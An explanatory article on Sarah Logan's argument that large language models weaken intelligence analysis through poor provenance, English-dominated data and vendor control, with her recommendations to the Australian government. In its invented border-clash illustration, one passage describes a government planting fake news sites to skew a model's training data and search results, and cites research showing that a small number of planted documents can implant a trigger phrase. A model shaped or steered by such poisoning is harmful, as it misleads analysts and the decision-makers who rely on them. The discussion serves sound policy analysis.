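# Sarah Logan on AI, intelligence agencies and the international politics of technology

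## Sarah Logan's career and research questions

Sarah Logan is an international relations scholar at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra who studies how information technology changes what states can know and control. Before entering academia, Logan worked as an intelligence analyst for the Australian government. In some recent writing, Logan argues that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, worsen two long-standing weaknesses in intelligence analysis. Logan has also written about counter-radicalisation policy in Britain and the United States, and about the internet and technology companies in Papua New Guinea and Asia.

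### From government analyst to academic

The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, says that Logan worked as a researcher at the Office of National Assessments and held a post in the Australian Parliament before entering academia. The office's staff combined intelligence from other agencies with diplomatic reporting and public material, and wrote assessments of political, strategic and economic developments abroad for the prime minister and other ministers. (The government replaced it with a larger body, the Office of National Intelligence, in 2018.) Logan's background is therefore in analysing intelligence rather than collecting it. Logan now criticises LLMs, but was an academic well before any agency could have given them to its analysts.

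Logan received a doctorate in international relations from ANU in 2014. Logan then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the law faculty of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney and was a member of the Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation there. According to ANU's profile, which lists an older job title of research fellow and lecturer, Logan returned to Canberra in 2019. By March 2026, when ANU announced a talk by Logan in its *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series*, Logan was a Senior Lecturer in the Department of International Relations.

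The common question in Logan's work is how technology interacts with what the ANU profile calls "traditional understandings of statehood, power and agency". Statehood here means roughly a government's claim to final authority over its own territory, which is harder to uphold when a foreign company runs the services citizens use to talk to one another. Such a company also has a kind of power that older theories of world politics, built around armies and treaties, do not describe well. Agency concerns who acts and who is responsible, which is harder to establish when software has contributed to a decision to go to war. Logan's listed interests are narrower and more practical: the future of open source intelligence (intelligence drawn from publicly available material), the rules for moving data between countries, privacy norms, and the geopolitics of technical standards. The announcement of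 Logan's 2024 seminar also mentions a study of how large technology companies affect states' capacity to control political violence.

From September 2018 to June 2019, Logan led a funded project on the law and policy principles that should guide the use of big data in defence, national security and policing. From April 2022 to July 2023, Logan was principal investigator on another, "AI for Social Good", which aimed to strengthen government frameworks for AI in Asia and the Pacific. An undated ANU biography also lists Logan as a project lead at Humanising Machine Intelligence, a research initiative at the university.

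### *Hold Your Friends Close*

Logan's doctoral thesis grew into a book, *Hold Your Friends Close*, which Oxford University Press published in December 2022 (an ANU announcement gives 2024). Logan (2022) asks why several countries have taken a soft approach to people who intend violence, answering homegrown extremism with debate training, sports competitions, citizenship education and information campaigns. People expect governments to meet terrorism with coercion, such as wider police powers, longer sentences and no-fly lists.

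Logan's 2014 thesis, also titled *Hold your friends close*, argues that counter-radicalisation policy originated in how the United States and the United Kingdom understood extremism inspired by Al-Qaeda. Both saw it as a new type of threat, because the attackers were citizens who rejected the idea that political life should be anchored in a secular institution such as the state. Their violence was therefore symbolic as well as physical, since it denied the political community to which the state took them to belong. On this reading, counter-radicalisation is part of a continuing negotiation over who belongs to that community and on what terms. Logan accepts that the policy is also shaped by constraints on liberal states, which cannot lock people up for what they believe and so have to persuade them.

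Scholars disagree about whether citizenship has been growing more liberal or contracting. Logan's main finding is that counter-radicalisation in both countries shows a considerable narrowing of the "ideational and informal aspects of citizenship". These are the beliefs and attachments that a state expects of its members, as distinct from their legal status.

*Hold Your Friends Close* sets detailed policy histories of the two countries inside a wider survey. Frank Foley, who has written on counterterrorism in Britain and France, says in his endorsement of the book that many countries converged on the broad features of the policy but differed on important details. This convergence fits Logan's account if many governments perceived the same threat, but it would also have occurred if they had copied one another. A close comparison of two allied countries is not the best way to distinguish these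 explanations.

Although the book is not mainly about technology, it addresses a problem close to the one in Logan's later work. Ideas from abroad reach a country's citizens, and the government is no longer sure what people it thought it knew are thinking. Intelligence agencies exist largely to reduce that kind of uncertainty.

### From collection to decision

Suppose a government's ministers or their officials ask whether troops massing across a neighbour's border are there for an exercise or an invasion. Collectors gather what they can from intercepted calls, satellite images, conversations with informants, embassy reporting and local news. Specialists translate and sort this material. Analysts compare it, weigh it against what they already know of the country, and write an assessment that gives a judgement and some indication of how sure they are. The minister may read a page of it and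 ask a further question, which starts the process again.

Some information is lost at each step. By the time the assessment reaches the minister, they can no longer see most of the raw reporting and have little chance of spotting a bad source. Analysts have to catch bad sources before then, which is why they care so much about provenance, meaning where a claim came from and how it reached them.

An analyst might receive two reports that the neighbour's army has ordered extra fuel. If both came from the same talkative colonel, they count as one report and don't confirm each other. If the colonel knows that someone is listening, the reports may be worthless or deliberately deceptive. The analyst couldn't tell any of this from their wording.

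In *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, the intelligence scholar Robert Dover writes that analysts once had to make meaning from scarce data, which meant attending to its provenance. He says they now face abundant, fast-arriving data, and part of their job is to find a machine's errors. Dover adds that even the most sophisticated systems remain highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries. A written standard for American analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires among other things that a reader can trace a judgement to its underlying sources. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* raises the research question of how anyone could verify that an LLM's output meets that requirement.

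The question is hard because of how developers build these models. They first assemble training data, a very large body of text mostly from the web, books and computer code. Software breaks the text into short pieces called tokens. The model starts as a network of billions of randomly set numbers. It receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can produce fluent text and has learned much about the subjects the text covers. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks judge correct or useful.

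After training, only the adjusted numbers remain. Thousands of documents may have influenced a given statement, but the model has no record of which ones. If a user asks where the statement came from, the model generates an answer in the same way it generated the statement.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a partial remedy. A search tool first pulls relevant documents from a chosen collection, and the model uses them to write its answer, so it can cite them and an analyst can open them. Air University rates such systems as exceptionally good at quick overviews of long documents. Retrieval restores the provenance of the documents, but not of what the model learned in training and uses to interpret them.

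Some of Logan's colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the way LLMs work. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, write that the models simply predict which symbol is likely to follow in a series, and that "they always make things up", with some of the results happening to match reality. This is a fair account of the first stage of training, but it leaves out the later stages, which reward correct answers, and it is a poor guide to how often a current model is right. The point about provenance does not depend on their claim, because an answer can be true and still be of limited use to an analyst who cannot find out what it is based on.

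In *Tell Me What You Don’t Know*, Logan (2024) calls the two weaknesses "information scarcity", where an agency can get and check too little data, and "epistemic scarcity", the limits on what anyone can soundly know from the data an agency has. She argues that LLMs worsen both, and traces this to the private firms that dominate data markets and to changes in intelligence since September 11.

### The ANU project on AI and the decision to go to war

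Logan wrote that article for a larger project, "Anticipating the Future of War". Erskine, a professor of international politics at ANU, led the project from 2022 to 2025 with a grant from the Australian Department of Defence. She and Miller, who is at Harvard, convened workshops in Canberra in June 2023 and July 2024. At a roundtable in July 2024, nine officials from four government departments commented on the researchers' policy briefs. Erskine's report to the department, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, collects the briefs, including Logan's. The contributors are responsible for the content of their own briefs. A shorter version of the report went to the UN Secretary-General, who had asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons.

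Most writing on military AI deals with the conduct of war, especially weapons that choose their own targets. Erskine and Miller ask about the earlier decision to resort to force. They see two ways AI could enter that decision. A state could hand part of it to a machine, as with an automated response to a cyberattack, or people could keep making the decision with advice from software that predicts what an adversary will do.

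The two describe more direct use of AI in such decisions as "imminent and inevitable", but acknowledge in the same article that their proposal remains speculative. It is least speculative in intelligence analysis, where AI already contributes and so plays an indirect part in decisions about war. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic partnered with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Palantir promised that the models would "dramatically improve intelligence analyses".

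The project's concerns fall under four "complications". The first is the displacement of human judgement. Deterrence rests on the assumption that the other side's choices are made by people who feel fear, can hold back and know how to read a signal. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, imagines a war that starts partly because an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot understand the meaning of a warning shot.

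The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces without question and, over time, to lose the skill to question it. The contributors disagree about how bad this is. Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen thinks reliance on such systems stunts the moral and political wisdom of those who decide on war, while Karina Vold of the University of Toronto thinks well-chosen tools could sharpen strategic reasoning and offset human fatigue. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that their trust varied with factors such as whether the use was lethal and whether a human had oversight.

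Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis raise the fourth complication (the third, Logan's, comes last). They argue that a state that builds AI into its procedures may become worse at reviewing its own conduct and learning from it, partly because systems trained on past data tend to project past patterns into the future.

Erskine places Logan's brief under the third complication, algorithmic opacity and its effect on legitimacy. Other states and a country's own citizens expect it to justify going to war. They may re-examine the decision years later, as Britain's official inquiry did with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the case for war relied on a system whose outputs nobody can audit, the government may be unable to explain its decision, or even to understand it fully. Logan's brief fits here because an LLM trained on data that the agency has never been able to inspect is one form of this problem,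 though Erskine and Miller note that most contributions fit under more than one heading.

Logan's second paper for the project fits there more clearly. In *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war*, Logan (2026) observes that Western democracies hold leaders to account for war largely through documents such as records of meetings, and that AI does not produce such documents. Much work on accountable AI tries to fill this gap by making AI systems more transparent. Logan looks instead to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which admitted new forms of evidence and assigned responsibility without complete records or absolute certainty about events.

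The comparison works well for inquiries held after a war. It helps less before one, because a tribunal can take years over its evidence, while a cabinet facing an attack may have only hours, during which ministers depend on what their analysts can vouch for.

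## Why Logan thinks language models weaken intelligence analysis

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state from 2001 to 2005, used to ask intelligence officers what they knew, then what they didn't know, and only then what they thought. The title of Logan's 2024 article, *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, echoes the second of these questions. An analyst working from a file of reports can usually describe what is missing from it. This is much harder with an LLM, because the agency did not choose the training data and has rarely been able to inspect it.

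### The argument in steps

Logan summarises the article in a policy brief in Erskine's report. Logan's argument about information scarcity begins with the commercial firms that dominate the collection of data for building LLMs and have few commercial incentives to cooperate with intelligence agencies. An agency therefore can't easily acquire the data it would need to build its own model. If it gets data from a vendor instead, it can't easily check whether the data is credible or whether outsiders could have interfered with it.

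Logan then supposes that an agency did get the training data. Much of it would come only from online sources, so English text would dominate it. Logan infers that this limits a model's ability to deliver truthful judgements that could inform a decision to go to war "in an ethical and accountable manner". Logan qualifies this argument about epistemic scarcity with the phrase "within the inherent limits of AI", which leaves open how much of the problem comes from the language of the data and how much from the technology.

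The inference also requires that text in other languages contain information that matters to the judgement and is missing from English text. This is plausible for a remote district where few people write in English, but less so for Norwegian monetary policy.

The conclusion also combines accuracy, provenance and accountability, although a judgement can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. A judgement may be accurate although nobody can trace its sources, and a claim may be false even when an analyst knows exactly where it came from. A government may have a correct, well-sourced judgement but no record of who relied on it, so that nobody can answer for the decision later. Better models improve accuracy, but whether provenance and accountability also improve depends mostly on the systems and procedures that agencies build around the models.

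American experience suggests how the two causes Logan names, private data markets and the changes in intelligence after September 11, are connected. Agencies that had mainly watched foreign governments now also had to find small groups of people living among millions of others. These people leave most of their traces in the records of phone companies and, more recently, app developers.

*AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an article on the American law and security site Just Security, describes how the National Security Agency used the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden exposed the programme, Congress reformed it and later closed it. Agencies now buy comparable data from brokers without a warrant. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more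 than 98 million downloads.

This history supports Logan's claim that agencies have come to depend on private collectors. It fits less well with the claim that firms have little reason to cooperate, since brokers make money from these sales. But developers do not mainly use location records to train LLMs, and a broker's willingness to sell them is weak evidence that an AI company would open its collection of text.

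### An illustration: a clash on a border

In an invented case, two non-English-speaking countries share a river border. Soldiers exchange fire at a crossing and four of them die. Local radio stations and village social media pages cover the clash in a regional language with two million speakers. International news agencies carry three paragraphs in English, based on a statement from one of the capitals. An analyst in Canberra asks an LLM whether the clash will escalate within a fortnight.

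The model's training data ended months before this clash, so it includes nothing about it. It does include plenty of English writing about the border, such as news reports and think-tank papers, and a little in the regional language. The English reports are a poor sample of what has happened there. Suppose there were 100 clashes in twenty years, 10 of which escalated, and the foreign press covered all 10 of those but only 10 of the other 90. Even if every report were accurate, someone who relied on them alone would think that half of the clashes escalated, when only one in ten did.

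If the model can search the web, it will find the news agency story and perhaps some of the village pages, which it may translate well. It won't find what people said on the radio if nobody transcribed it, or what they wrote in closed messaging groups. It also won't find an embassy cable reporting that the local commander has fallen out with the general staff, unless the agency has connected the model to its own files.

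One of the two governments also wants foreigners to believe that the other side always shoots first. It sets up forty websites that look like local newspapers and fills them with English articles about past provocations. Some of these pages end up in a model's training data, and others appear in its search results. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of different sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Changing a model's account of a border dispute is a different and probably harder task, but a government could plant far more than 250 documents.

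The analyst can check much of this. They can open the pages the model retrieved and notice that three of them repeat the same press statement. They can ask a linguist to listen to the radio, or ask the model again in the regional language and compare the answers. But they can't find out how much the forty websites influenced the model during training, and the company that built it may not be able to tell them. If the model puts the chance of escalation at 60 per cent, the analyst has sources for only part of that estimate.

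### What AI firms will and won't sell

Logan's premise about incentives has weakened since 2024, because AI companies evidently do see reasons to work with defence customers. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that they have since lifted the bans, which has created opportunities for smaller states to license the companies' models for military purposes. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

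But they are selling the use of a finished model. A model can run on a classified network, cut off from its maker, while its training text stays with the company. Deeks, the law professor who also contributed to Erskine's report, recommends that defence departments write contracts giving them good visibility into a vendor's data sets, training processes and system limitations. Departments would not need such clauses if vendors routinely offered this visibility. In the border case, a right to search the training data would let the agency look for the forty websites, but it would not show which documents influenced a particular answer.

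An agency can depend less on vendors by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers learned in training, and running it on its own computers. This partly addresses Logan's worry that agencies can't easily build their own models. It does little for provenance, because most developers of open-weight models don't publish the training data. Sarah Myers West, a co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, separately objects to military use of commercial models because their training data may include personal information from the open web.

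The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest recent case of cooperation breaking down. Just Security reports that the military had integrated Anthropic's Claude into its classified systems under a contract that prohibited using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then moved to bar the company from defence contracting by labelling it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

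Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a judge in Northern California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, which does not hear appeals from California, upheld the label over one dissent. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was then weighing its options.

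The quarrel is only indirect evidence for Logan, because it was about what the customer could do with the model, while Logan's premise is about access to data. It does show that a firm can have non-commercial reasons for refusing an agency's terms. It also shows how an analyst could lose a tool they had come to rely on, for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Smaller customers have less bargaining power than the Pentagon. In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) argues from an Australian perspective that a few technology companies are now national security actors in their own right, and that smaller states lose some autonomy as a result. Hammond-Errey cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Even the US government has to fight over the terms on which it uses a model, so Australia is unlikely to gain access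 to the training data simply by requesting it.

### An early test and a hopeful forecast

Coulthart, Keller and Young tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare in June 2023. They organised the test around Powell's three requests. For the request to say what an analyst knows, they gave the model news articles about Washington hearings on TikTok and asked for short memos with the main point first. The model could take only two articles at a time, but its memos were of similar quality from one run to the next.

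To test GPT-4 on what an analyst doesn't know, Coulthart and colleagues asked it about matters outside its training data, which ended in 2021. GPT-4 often replied that it could not answer, but they still thought plausible but false answers were by far the greatest risk of using such models in intelligence. To test it on what an analyst thinks, they had it criticise the Iran section of the US intelligence community's 2023 threat assessment. It picked out vague passages about cyber capabilities and suggested a clearer timeline for a possible nuclear weapon.

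Coulthart and colleagues also had GPT-4 assess whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The model used analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which an analyst lists possible explanations or outcomes and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Given the steps of the method and some background on the war, it produced three hypotheses, filled in the table and concluded that Russia would most likely use the weapons only as a bargaining tool. They compared the result to a first draft by an entry-level analyst.

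The test had no comparison group, and its designers called it preliminary. It is also long out of date as a measure of what LLMs can do. GPT-4 chose the three hypotheses, and an analyst who starts from a ready-made list is less likely to notice a possibility missing from it. This problem may have grown as LLMs have improved, because analysts are less likely to redo a polished draft than a clumsy one.

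The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) were more hopeful than Logan. They held workshops in Washington and Canberra in November 2023 and February 2024, and published the results as SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024). The contributors expected that within three years LLMs would probably be far better than existing models, and would solve complex problems and quickly produce well-reasoned assessments.

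They accepted that agencies' caution was well-founded at the time, given the technical limits of the models and the lack of clear legal guidance. But they criticised a common view among analysts that AI was "just another software tool". They argued that managers should stop planning around what models could do in 2024 and make reasoned bets on the next three to five years, and that managers should automate parts of the work, build teams that combine people and machines, and train their staff accordingly.

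SCSP's forecast about capability has held up well, and an agency that had planned around the models of 2024 would have planned badly. But Logan's argument is only partly a forecast about capability. Like Logan, SCSP treats transparency, explainability and accountability as core requirements, but the two disagree about how far progress in AI will solve the problem.

### What better models can fix

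Progress in language models helps most where an agency already holds the information. Coulthart and colleagues quote an estimate that keeping up with everything written about a single second-tier country meant reading about 20,000 words a day in 1995 and close to 200,000 in 2015, which is more than any analyst reads. SCSP points out that people who collate evidence by hand are liable to miss the one report that contradicts their argument. A model that searches an agency's own files can show the analyst that report, with its source attached.

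This is also the best way to reconcile Logan with Dover, who thinks analysts now have too much information. Information scarcity in Logan's sense can get worse while the total amount of data grows, if agencies can obtain or check less of it. Retrieval from an agency's own files helps with checking, because the agency usually knows how it got each document, but it doesn't help with events on which the agency collected nothing.

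The evidence on language supports Logan's argument less well, at least on accuracy. When GPT-4 was released in 2023, OpenAI translated a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects into 26 languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5 per cent in English, 78.5 per cent in Swahili and 62 per cent in Telugu, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. In 24 of the 26 languages, it did better than the previous model, GPT-3.5, had in English. Much of what a model learns from English text evidently carries over into other languages, and newer models have presumably narrowed the gaps.

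But a translated exam tests, in Telugu, subjects that English-language textbooks cover. It does not measure whether a model has learned what people in a Telugu-speaking district wrote about last year's floods, let alone what they said and never wrote down. Logan's point about English therefore holds in a narrower form. The problem is more that the online record of some places is thin, and foreigners wrote much of it, than that models read other languages badly. Coulthart and colleagues add that as models write more of the text online, and developers train new models on it, those models may reinforce existing ways of thinking. Adversaries would then have more opportunities for surprise.

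Analysts also have to state how sure they are. Just Security cites a study in which five LLMs overestimated by 20 to 60 per cent the probability that their answers were correct. This is also a problem of accuracy, and developers can reduce it by testing a model's stated confidence against results. Such testing would be harder for the border clash, because wars are rare and an agency may wait years to learn whether its forecasts come true as often as it predicted.

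Provenance improves much more slowly than accuracy, because even a better model keeps no record of which training documents shaped its answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton University paper, makes the related argument that intelligence is "not just a high-stakes version of typical LLM use", because some basic tendencies of LLMs diverge from what intelligence work needs. It proposes redesigning the systems around the model. Someone who uses an LLM to fix a computer program can test the fix by running the program, so they have little need to know where it came from, but the analyst in Canberra has no such test before the minister has to decide.

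Analysts could treat what a model learned in training as a source of questions and leads, and accept a factual claim only when they can attach a document to it. This would meet most of Logan's objection about provenance, but it would slow the work somewhat. The model would still influence which documents analysts look at and which hypotheses they consider.

To support accountability, an agency can record the question, the model version, the documents retrieved and the changes the analyst made. An inquiry could then establish who relied on what, even if nobody could explain why the model had ranked one report above another. This record depends on the agency's procedures, and a more accurate model would not make it more complete.

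SCSP's contributors thought that the review of analysts' drafts, where several people check the same work, involved a lot of human redundancy and could probably become more efficient. Saving time on this review is particularly risky when assessments are written with an LLM, because a reviewer who knows the country is one of the few people likely to ask where a sentence came from.

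## What Logan recommends to the Australian government

Logan's policy brief ends with five recommendations, mostly about how agencies buy, oversee and discuss LLMs. Logan mostly doesn't specify who in government should carry them out. Judging by their titles, none of the nine officials who discussed the briefs in July 2024 worked for an intelligence agency. Erskine submitted the shorter UN version of the project's report under General Assembly resolution 79/239.

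### Buying or building

Logan first asks the government to decide whether its defence and intelligence agencies should buy LLMs, develop their own or do both. This recommendation addresses information scarcity, because the choice determines who can inspect the training data. The ministers responsible for Defence and the Office of National Intelligence would probably make the decision, since it would commit several agencies to large costs.

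A state that trains its own model knows what went into it and can leave out a known propaganda site. But this would do little about epistemic scarcity, because the model would still learn from much the same web text. An agency that buys a model gets a capable one sooner but has to accept the vendor's secrecy. The most practical course for a country of Australia's size is probably to run an open-weight model on government computers and connect it to classified files.

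Logan wants the resulting policy to limit the weaknesses of LLMs "in autonomous decision-making". This is narrower than Logan's argument, which is largely about people who read a model's output and then make a judgement. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) is the independent official who reviews the conduct of Australia's intelligence agencies. Christopher Jessup, who then held the post, found in *Preliminary Inquiry* (2024) that the agencies were not yet using AI for autonomous action or decisions. A policy that followed Logan's wording exactly would not have applied to anything they were doing at the time.

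### Procurement rules, and how agencies treat rules

Logan's second recommendation is sector-wide procurement guidelines and oversight for generative AI tools in "decision-making chains", because a vendor's data is difficult to check. Agencies that buy together could ask for terms that each would struggle to get alone, such as a summary of training sources, notice before the vendor changes the model, and the right to run their own tests. Defence, the Office of National Intelligence and the Department of Finance, which administers the government's general procurement rules, would be the obvious bodies to write the guidelines.

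Parliament and the national auditor have similar worries about AI use in the rest of government. According to Mondaq's *The growth of AI use amongst government agencies*, a parliamentary committee's 2025 report on public sector AI had "proceed with caution" in its title, and the Australian National Audit Office lists lack of transparency among the risks. Guidelines can't make a vendor agree to the terms, however.

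Osonde Osoba, another contributor to Erskine's report, supports governance programmes for military AI but describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient programmes slow a state's decisions and weaken deterrence. This objection applies more strongly to checks on each use of a tool during a crisis than to rules about buying it, which agencies can apply months earlier.

A study that Logan co-wrote before the work on LLMs gives some idea of how such rules might fare. In *Rules in information sharing for security*, Chan, Logan and Bennett Moses (2022) ask why security agencies share information with one another or withhold it. Earlier research had identified legal and policy constraints, rivalry and mistrust between agencies, and technology as barriers. They adapted a framework from the criminologist Richard Ericson, which distinguishes the contexts in which people follow rules, and applied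 it to an Australian case study. They treat rules as a system of trust, on which the decision to share or withhold depends. Their main finding is that law, culture and technology are intertwined in how they restrict or allow access.

If one agency tests an LLM and finds that it misreads a dialect, the law may allow it to warn another agency, but the testers may fear that the warning would reveal whose conversations they used. The two agencies' computer systems may also not connect. A guideline telling agencies to share test results would remove neither obstacle. The study is about information sharing rather than AI, and a single case study can't establish which barrier matters most across the sector. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that written guidelines alone would change much.

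### Data markets and the claimed authoritarian advantage

Logan also wants Australia to regulate data markets, in which private firms collect, sell and license data, and to use its alliances to regulate its own access to them. These measures address the private control of data that leads to information scarcity. Parliament could restrict what brokers collect and sell in Australia, and ministers could negotiate with the United States about data held there.

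These two aims partly conflict. Stricter rules would protect Australians, including from foreign governments that buy data about them, but could leave Australia's own agencies with less data to buy. Getting data through an ally would also make Australia depend on another government instead of a company, and that government may know little more than the broker did about where the data came from.

Logan's interest in data markets is connected to the brief's argument that Western states such as Australia are at "an operational disadvantage" because authoritarian states can harvest online data with greater legal compliance from private firms. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A Chinese company has no independent court in which to contest a demand, whereas Anthropic, a US company, could refuse the Pentagon's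 terms and sue.

Democracies often have to ask technology companies for help. In July 2026 Krissy Barrett, the commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, went to the United States to meet technology companies and security agencies. *Behind Australia’s AI push is greater surveillance* (Issa, 2026) quotes her hope that the companies "can be the digital penicillin of our time".

But Western agencies can also pay. The American purchases of location data described earlier were part of a wider practice. A panel that advised the US Director of National Intelligence in 2022 thought that agencies were acquiring so much commercial data that they should start to catalogue it. Western governments can also compel companies to help. American agencies have used a 2008 law to make US companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, and a 2018 Australian law lets agencies order technology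 companies to help them reach encrypted messages. Courts or other reviewers limit these powers, so authoritarian states probably get compliance more easily, but the difference is smaller than Logan's brief implies.

It also matters whose data a state can get. Governments can most easily compel firms in their own territory, and most of those firms know more about the local population than about foreigners. Their data is very useful for finding dissidents but less useful for foreign intelligence. The United States is an exception because its technology companies have customers in most of the world. Australia has no technology companies of that size and limited power over foreign ones, so Logan's claim fits Australia better than it fits Western states in general.

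Data from authoritarian states can also be worse evidence. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead people to act together. The state may keep copies of deleted posts, but it has no record of what people decided not to write. An LLM trained on the surviving text could badly underestimate the chance of a protest.

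Coercion distorts some kinds of data more than others. People can't easily avoid leaving payment and phone location records, which remain informative even when a state seizes them. But statements of opinion become much less reliable if the speaker expects the police to read them. Authoritarian states therefore have a greater advantage in tracking people than in judging what they think or intend, which fits Logan's argument about epistemic scarcity.

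### Sceptical use and the Inspector-General's findings

Logan's last recommendation is for agencies to discuss the accuracy of AI tools across the sector, including the limits of the tools' language and sources. It addresses epistemic scarcity more directly than the other recommendations. According to an IGIS report Logan cites, many agencies have set up AI governance boards and are attending to ethics. Logan argues that ethical use in national security also includes "well-informed, sceptical use".

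On this view, doubting a tool is part of an analyst's ethical duty. A tool can be lawful and free of prejudice and still be wrong, and its errors could contribute to a war. The doubt has to be well informed, because an analyst who distrusts everything will also reject correct answers. In the invented border clash, an analyst who knows that the model was trained on little text in the regional language would doubt its forecast of escalation, but might reasonably rely on its translation of a press statement.

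Jessup carried out the IGIS inquiry into AI between January and April 2024. He sent written questions to six agencies and followed up where necessary. The agencies were at different stages. They used AI mainly to make sense of large, complex datasets and to support human analysts, though a few wanted to explore more autonomous systems. Some had ethics boards, and some used AI to audit other AI models. Jessup also found evidence that agencies were examining training datasets for bias.

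Jessup thought the most prominent risk was that biased data or algorithms would influence decisions, and also warned of automation bias. But Jessup found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights and saw no need to change how the office oversaw the agencies. The report recommends that agencies keep adapting their governance of AI, looking for ways to make systems more transparent and easier to audit, and talking to policymakers about the law.

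This is only partly reassuring, because most of the evidence came from the agencies' own answers. The published report gives no figures on how often any tool is right, and it doesn't mention LLMs specifically. The IGIS's job is to check whether agencies act lawfully, properly and consistently with human rights, so a lawful tool that is often wrong could pass. Logan's call for discussions about accuracy addresses this gap.

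IGIS's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026) notes that agencies' use of AI is increasing, and that the office's jurisdiction grew from six agencies to ten on 4 June 2026. The office has a seconded technical adviser but does not use AI in its core oversight. According to IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), the office had 49 ongoing employees in mid-2025, and its inquiries across several agencies that year dealt with warrants and the handling of especially sensitive information rather than AI.

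The 2024 inquiry therefore appears to be the office's fullest public account of how agencies use AI, and it is now old. New Zealand's Inspector-General, Brendan Horsley, published a more recent account in June, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of a review of two agencies' current and planned use of AI. The Australian Signals Directorate, which collects electronic intelligence and handles cyber security, used some AI tools to compile its 2026 report on cyber threats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia Warns of 'Unprecedented' AI Threat* (2026). Outside experts can look for mistakes in that public report, but not in a classified assessment.

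Logan suggests that the discussions could include a "sandbox-style testing and demonstration ground", an isolated environment where staff try out tools before buying them. The Office of National Intelligence could plausibly run it. Testers might give a model the documents that analysts had before a past crisis, ask for an assessment and compare the answer with what happened. However, if the model's training data include later accounts of the crisis, it may repeat the known outcome. Testers would need cases more recent than the training data, and there are few. A sandbox would therefore be more useful for finding problems such as invented citations or poor handling of a language than for testing forecasts of war.

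### National security and Australia's AI safety rules

Logan's remaining recommendation is to include national security agencies in the government's wider discussions of AI safety, such as those run by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, "rather than carving out wholesale exceptions for that sector". She thinks agencies would benefit even if the final guidelines did not apply to them. This would help with both kinds of scarcity, because agencies could learn from other departments about failures in models they also use. The agencies would be asked to participate but not to comply, so they could ignore what they heard.

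Jessup also wants agencies to talk to policymakers, but for a different reason. Principles written for services that deal with citizens do not always suit covert work, and Jessup thinks they might hinder some important uses of AI. Agencies could therefore go to the same meetings either to learn about safety or to argue for exemptions.

The government's first policy on the responsible use of AI, which took effect in September 2024, already exempted the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, though they could adopt parts of it voluntarily. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, finds that Britain's intelligence agencies can similarly be exempted from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law.

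IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports that the National Archives surveyed 175 Australian government agencies in late 2025 and found that 87 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent used it to manage information. The survey was not specific to intelligence agencies.

Federal, state and territory leaders discussed "Australia’s new artificial intelligence laws" in August, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026). On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory standards for companies that develop the most advanced models and a regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Ten days later the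 regulator was still only planned, as EconoTimes reported in *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

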